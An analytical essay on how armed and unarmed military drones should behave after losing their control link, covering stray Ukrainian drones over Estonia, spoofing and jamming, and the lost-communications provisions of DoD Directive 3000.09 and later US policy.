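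Keeping the procedure secret helps only for a while. An opponent can jam a drone for a few minutes, watch which way it turns and how long it waits, and prepare for the next flight. But air traffic controllers need the drone to be predictable. To address both problems, crews could change the holding point and the route home for each flight and tell only their own controllers, though they would have more coordinates to enter.

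The return should also not depend entirely on satellite navigation. A drone needs an accurate position to land, but only a rough one to leave hostile territory. If its satellite fix jumps or disappears soon after the link fails, it could ignore the fix and fly towards friendly airspace by inertial navigation. With a drift of one nautical mile an hour, it would be about three miles off after three hours, close enough for a launch crew to reach it by radio. Shepard and colleagues similarly recommend that civilian drones be able to detect spoofing and then switch to a mode that works without GPS.

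Some protections against spoofing depend on the control link. Proposals to add digital signatures to civilian GPS would let a receiver check that a signal was genuine. Under one proposal, a drone working alone might wait up to five minutes for the key to each signature, while the control link could deliver the keys in under two seconds. Humphreys told Congress that this faster check would stop working if somebody compromised the link. A drone in its lost-link procedure would therefore lose the faster check when spoofing is most dangerous.

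### Stray strike drones over Estonia

In 2026, Ukrainian strike drones repeatedly strayed into NATO countries because of navigation errors of some kind. They were heading for targets in northwestern Russia, including the port of Ust-Luga in Leningrad Oblast, which borders Estonia.

Many of these drones may have no control link to lose. A long-range strike drone can fly a stored route from launch to target without contacting anyone. A drone flown this way has no lost-link procedure and keeps going by default, so these incidents are evidence about the "continue" default but provide little evidence about lost-link procedures.

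Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days, and that six had come down on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The dates reported account for five of the six:

- On 25 March a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant.
- On 31 March one fell in Lake Peipus and another near Hammaste.
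- On 19 May a Romanian air force jet shot one down.
- On 24 August wreckage turned up near Aakre, and the authorities don't know when that drone arrived.

Most of the others stayed in Estonian airspace for only minutes. Herem noted that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia over the same period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into the country. The total share that went off course must be higher, because drones also strayed into Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, and others may have done so over Russia.

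Herem said the drones may have strayed because someone set a route incorrectly, equipment failed, or Russian air defences interfered with them electronically or physically damaged them. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace. Herem saw no reason to doubt this, and the surviving drone parts contained no evidence against it.

These causes call for different remedies. A second person checking the coordinates could catch a wrong route before launch, but that wouldn't help a drone that Russian jamming had pushed off course. When a drone is flying near a border, even a small error can carry it across. A drone that loses satellite navigation and flies three degrees off its intended heading is about 10 kilometres off course after 200 kilometres.

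A larger error probably caused one flight on 11 November. That drone crossed Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia near Krabi, which looks more like the result of a badly wrong route or a falsified position than a slow drift, though Herem said nobody had a confirmed explanation. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that it was one of at least four drones that strayed into the Baltic states that night. NATO scrambled jets, and one of the shelter warnings covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people.

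It is hard to tell from the ground where a drone like this will go. On 1 September the Estonian air force detected around a dozen near the border. One headed for the city of Narva, and Estonia activated its air defences and warned the public, but the drone turned back towards Russia without crossing (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). About half an hour later, another entered the southeast of the country. Ukraine couldn't have told Estonia where either drone was going, because no crew was in contact with them.

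### Border limits and self-destruction

A border limit, such as the automatic engine cut-off that could have stopped the 2009 Reaper, could catch a wrongly entered route as long as the drone calculates its position correctly. It works badly against spoofing, because a drone that is over Estonia but calculates that it is 20 kilometres inside Russia will not react. Russia could also use the limit as a defence by sending false signals that make an attacking drone calculate that it has crossed the border while it is still over Russia.

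A self-destruct timer doesn't depend on position. If a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour destroyed itself 15 minutes after its planned arrival, it could overshoot its target by no more than 45 kilometres. But a timer wouldn't stop a drone that strayed an hour before it was due to arrive, and self-destruction over a neutral country could still drop burning wreckage on people.

Combining the methods would cover more cases. A drone could compare its satellite fix with its inertial estimate and, if the two disagreed by more than a set distance, turn onto a heading away from the nearest neutral border. Some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded would then fail. Ukraine could lose many attacks this way, because its drones presumably meet jamming on most flights over Russia.

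Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and Herem said that more radar and acoustic sensors would significantly improve the country's monitoring. Estonia has weapons suitable for shooting the drones down, but keeping them ready around the clock all year would require more than 1,000 people. Herem said that it would not be reasonable to call up reservists for this in peacetime.

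## What an armed drone may do without a link

When an armed drone loses its link, where it flies and whether it may still use its weapons are separate questions. The Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan in 2009 was off course and carrying bombs, but it could not select a target. A drone that selects its own targets could fly where its crew intended and still attack something that no person had chosen.

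### Why a Reaper can't attack without its crew

On a Reaper, people find the target, aim the laser that guides the missile and command the release. They do all of this over the command link, so the aircraft can't start an attack when the link fails. The emergency mission only gives it a route to fly, so its weapons stay on board by default.

This protection is weaker if only the return link fails, because a release command could in principle still reach the aircraft over the command link while the crew cannot see what is below. Muting removes that possibility, which is another reason to do it early.

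A missile already in the air is a harder case. The crew normally guides it with a laser spot, which they can move to open ground if somebody walks into view, but nobody can move the spot once the link fails.

A weapon that selects its own targets doesn't need any of these commands. It fires unless someone orders it not to, so if the link is lost, it can still attack and nobody can stop it. A Reaper can't fire after losing its link because it needs its crew's approval.

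Designers can make an autonomous weapon hold its fire when the link fails, but an opponent could then disarm it by jamming. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons to build such a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that without a link most of today's drones become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". That description fits small battlefield drones better than a Reaper, which has an emergency mission to fly when it loses its link.

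It is unclear how far any country has reduced its armed drones' dependence on a link. According to a CSIS paper, nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the paper, CSIS describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, which seems to conflict with the earlier claim.

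### The lost-communications rule of 2012

The main American policy on this is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The first version (2012) contains one sentence on lost communications, which covers semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. These weapons must be designed so that, if communications fail or degrade, they do not select and engage a target or specific group of targets that an authorised human operator has not already selected. Instructing crews to prevent this would not satisfy the rule.

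A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets, and time the shot. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a critique of the policy, counts remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous, which would put the Reaper under the rule.

The rule doesn't specify where the aircraft should go. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it never applied to the RQ-170 or the Global Hawk. It also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that this leaves out the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

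The rule doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A weapon that chooses new targets after losing its link falls outside the semi-autonomous category. Unless another exemption covers it, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in an urgent case.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not require a human in the decision to use lethal force against a person. In 2021 even General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said he believed that current policy did.

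### What changed in 2023

The second version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced the first in January 2023, has no rule specifically about lost communications.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not engage targets that no operator has selected | No specific rule |
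| An attack that the weapon can't complete as intended | It must stop or seek operator input if it can't finish in the intended time | The same, with limits on area and other conditions as well as time |
| A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes | No explicit rule | Needs senior approval unless another exemption applies |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a drone | Need senior approval | Need no senior approval if they target only equipment |
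| Request for a waiver in an urgent case | Three senior officials together | Any one of four senior officials |

Much of the old rule survives indirectly. A drone that switched to choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode, and any such mode removes the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The drafters may have thought this made the old sentence redundant. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, comments in *NOTEWORTHY* on the changes he considers most significant, but he doesn't mention the deletion. Human Rights Watch doesn't mention it either, although it criticises the removal of several references to "control".

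The deletion still seems to matter for some weapons. The 2012 rule concerned a weapon's design, while the exemption in the 2023 text depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. According to the online journal Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. The 2012 rule required such a weapon, if carried on a drone, to be designed not to move on to new targets when communications failed. The new text relies on general requirements, such as realistic testing against an enemy's countermeasures. Good testers would probably think of jamming, but no rule specific to lost communications requires them to test whether the weapon would move on to new targets.

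The new exemption for weapons that defend drones leaves a more obvious gap. As Scharre explains, the old exemption for supervised autonomous weapons required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Nobody is aboard a drone, so the operator can intervene only over the link.

The definitions in the 2023 text could partly fill this gap. A supervised weapon must let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a failure, and the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Under a strict reading, a weapon that keeps firing after losing its link would not qualify as supervised. But the directive contains no explicit statement of this, and an attacker might well jam the drone first, cutting the link just when its defensive weapon would be choosing targets.

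### Completing an attack or choosing a new target

Suppose an operator selects a convoy of three trucks, and the link fails before the drone fires. If the drone then attacks those trucks, it is completing an attack that a person ordered, but if it attacks a fourth truck that has just joined them, it is choosing a new target.

The 2023 text clarifies this distinction by defining a "specific target group" as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a type of target. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a target, and a drone that acts on this instruction is an autonomous weapon. Scharre considers this the most important clarification in the new version.

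A drone can lose track of even a properly selected target. If a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour passes behind a hill and stays out of sight for two minutes, it can travel two kilometres and could be anywhere in an area of up to about 12.6 square kilometres. Picking it out again among similar trucks is very close to choosing a new target. If the drone had kept the truck in view throughout, it would be much easier to argue that it was completing the original attack.

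A weapon that can't complete its attack within the limits on time and area must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it has to stop, or at least wait for the link to return. Scharre reads the 2023 version of the directive as preventing the department from fielding autonomous weapons with no limits on time and geography. But the directive sets no figures, so a commander could allow two minutes or several hours.

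The surroundings can also change after the operator selects a target. If a bus stops beside the selected truck, the operator's earlier decision didn't account for the harm the attack could now cause. A cautious default would be to finish an attack only if the missile is already in flight, and otherwise to hold fire until a person can look again. The directive permits this but doesn't require it. Under this default, an opponent who jammed the link before launch would prevent the attack.

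### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered another update of the directive. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. (The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) Just Security reported that the update was still pending on 24 July. It isn't clear whether the department has issued it since, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

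The memorandum can be used to argue both for and against making a weapon hold its fire when it loses its link. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A lost link takes away one or both of these abilities, which is a reason to make the weapon hold its fire. But the White House also wants to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, and an adversary with a jammer can disable a weapon that holds its fire whenever it loses its link.

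One compromise would be to give the weapon a short time to finish an attack that an operator had ordered, and then require it to hold its fire. The memorandum doesn't specify which of these options to use. It also calls for a classified annex, so some of the detailed rules may never become public.

CSIS argues that the update should widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. This would matter for lost links because the operator could lose contact with the software while it was still connected to the drones. Each drone would keep receiving valid commands, so none would start its lost-link procedure. The software would need its own lost-link rule. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to a complete overhaul, but either approach could include such a rule.

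### Airworthiness rules for the flight itself

Airworthiness rules cover where the aircraft goes. NATO's standard for fixed-wing drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms, STANAG 4671, requires each system to have a lost-link strategy, which the manufacturer must set out in the flight manual. The aircraft must try to re-establish the link automatically, and the crew must get a visible and audible alert if the link is lost completely.

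Under the standard, a manufacturer can propose a return, a loiter or something else, as long as the certifying authority accepts it. None of the four default behaviours is required. The standard doesn't cover carrying or releasing weapons, so a drone could fully comply without anyone having examined what its weapons do after a lost link.

The required alert would not have saved the Predator of March 2016, whose crew already knew that the link had failed.

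The FAA's approvals for American civil airspace, which fix a lost-link procedure for each aircraft and mission, likewise leave the weapons to the military.

### Standard procedures or mission-specific ones

With standard lost-link procedures, controllers wouldn't have to look up whether a particular drone turns back after one minute or eight, and crews changing units wouldn't have to learn new ones. Manufacturers could also test one sequence thoroughly instead of relying on hundreds of plans that nobody has flown.

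Uniform lost-link procedures would also help in a war zone. If every drone turned for home after four minutes without a link, for example, a radar operator who saw one still flying towards a border after five would know that something was wrong. That would save time if commanders had to have it shot down.

A standard lost-link route can't suit every flight, because borders, terrain, weather and the location of the nearest launch crew differ between missions. An opponent could also learn a procedure that never changed.

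It is probably better to standardise the structure of lost-link procedures and leave the contents to the crew. Every drone could send the same transponder code, go through the same stages in the same order, and use the same plan format. Crews would fill in the waypoints, altitudes and holding points, and could shorten the standard wait when a border was close. Planning software could flag any departure from the standard for a second person to check.

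It seems lost-link rules should be stricter for weapons than for routes, because a drone that turns the wrong way may still reconnect, but nobody can undo an attack on the wrong target. A rule to hold fire also works at any location, so the crew doesn't have to update it during the flight. The main argument for exceptions is that holding fire would make a weapon useless on a strike deep in jammed territory, where the crew expects to lose the link. A commander could approve such an exception before launch, for named targets and a fixed period.

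### Collaborative Combat Aircraft and loitering munitions

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. They are a difficult case for any lost-link rule because they are supposed to work close to an enemy who will try to jam them, and the pilot supervising them may be busy flying a fighter. A drone that turns for home as soon as the link drops leaves the fighter without its support in the middle of a battle, but one that carries on may be flying armed among friendly aircraft whose crews no longer know what it will do.

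The Air Force does not appear to have published how these aircraft behave when the link fails, including how long they wait, whether they return to base or try to rejoin the fighter, and whether they may finish an attack the pilot has already ordered. Under the 2023 text, a version that could select its own targets would need senior approval unless an exemption applied, but outsiders might not learn whether a review took place. When Human Rights Watch and other groups attended a Pentagon briefing in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

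A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it dives onto a target. Some types, such as the American Switchblade, let the operator call off the attack late in the dive. This is a useful protection if a civilian appears, but it requires a working link.

The link is also more likely to fail during the dive, because hills and buildings can block a line-of-sight radio as the munition descends. The designer must decide whether the munition then breaks off or continues. If it breaks off whenever it loses the signal, it will abandon many attacks that the operator still wanted. If it continues, the operator may be unable to call it off in the last few seconds, when the picture is clearest and a mistake is easiest to see.

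Both versions of the directive would allow the munition to continue its attack if the operator had selected the target and the attack stayed within the intended limits. There seems to be no detailed public account of whether makers have built these munitions to continue or break off, or of whether one that breaks off climbs to wait for the link, crashes somewhere empty or destroys itself. An advertised ability to call off an attack therefore doesn't show what happens when the operator's command can't get through.
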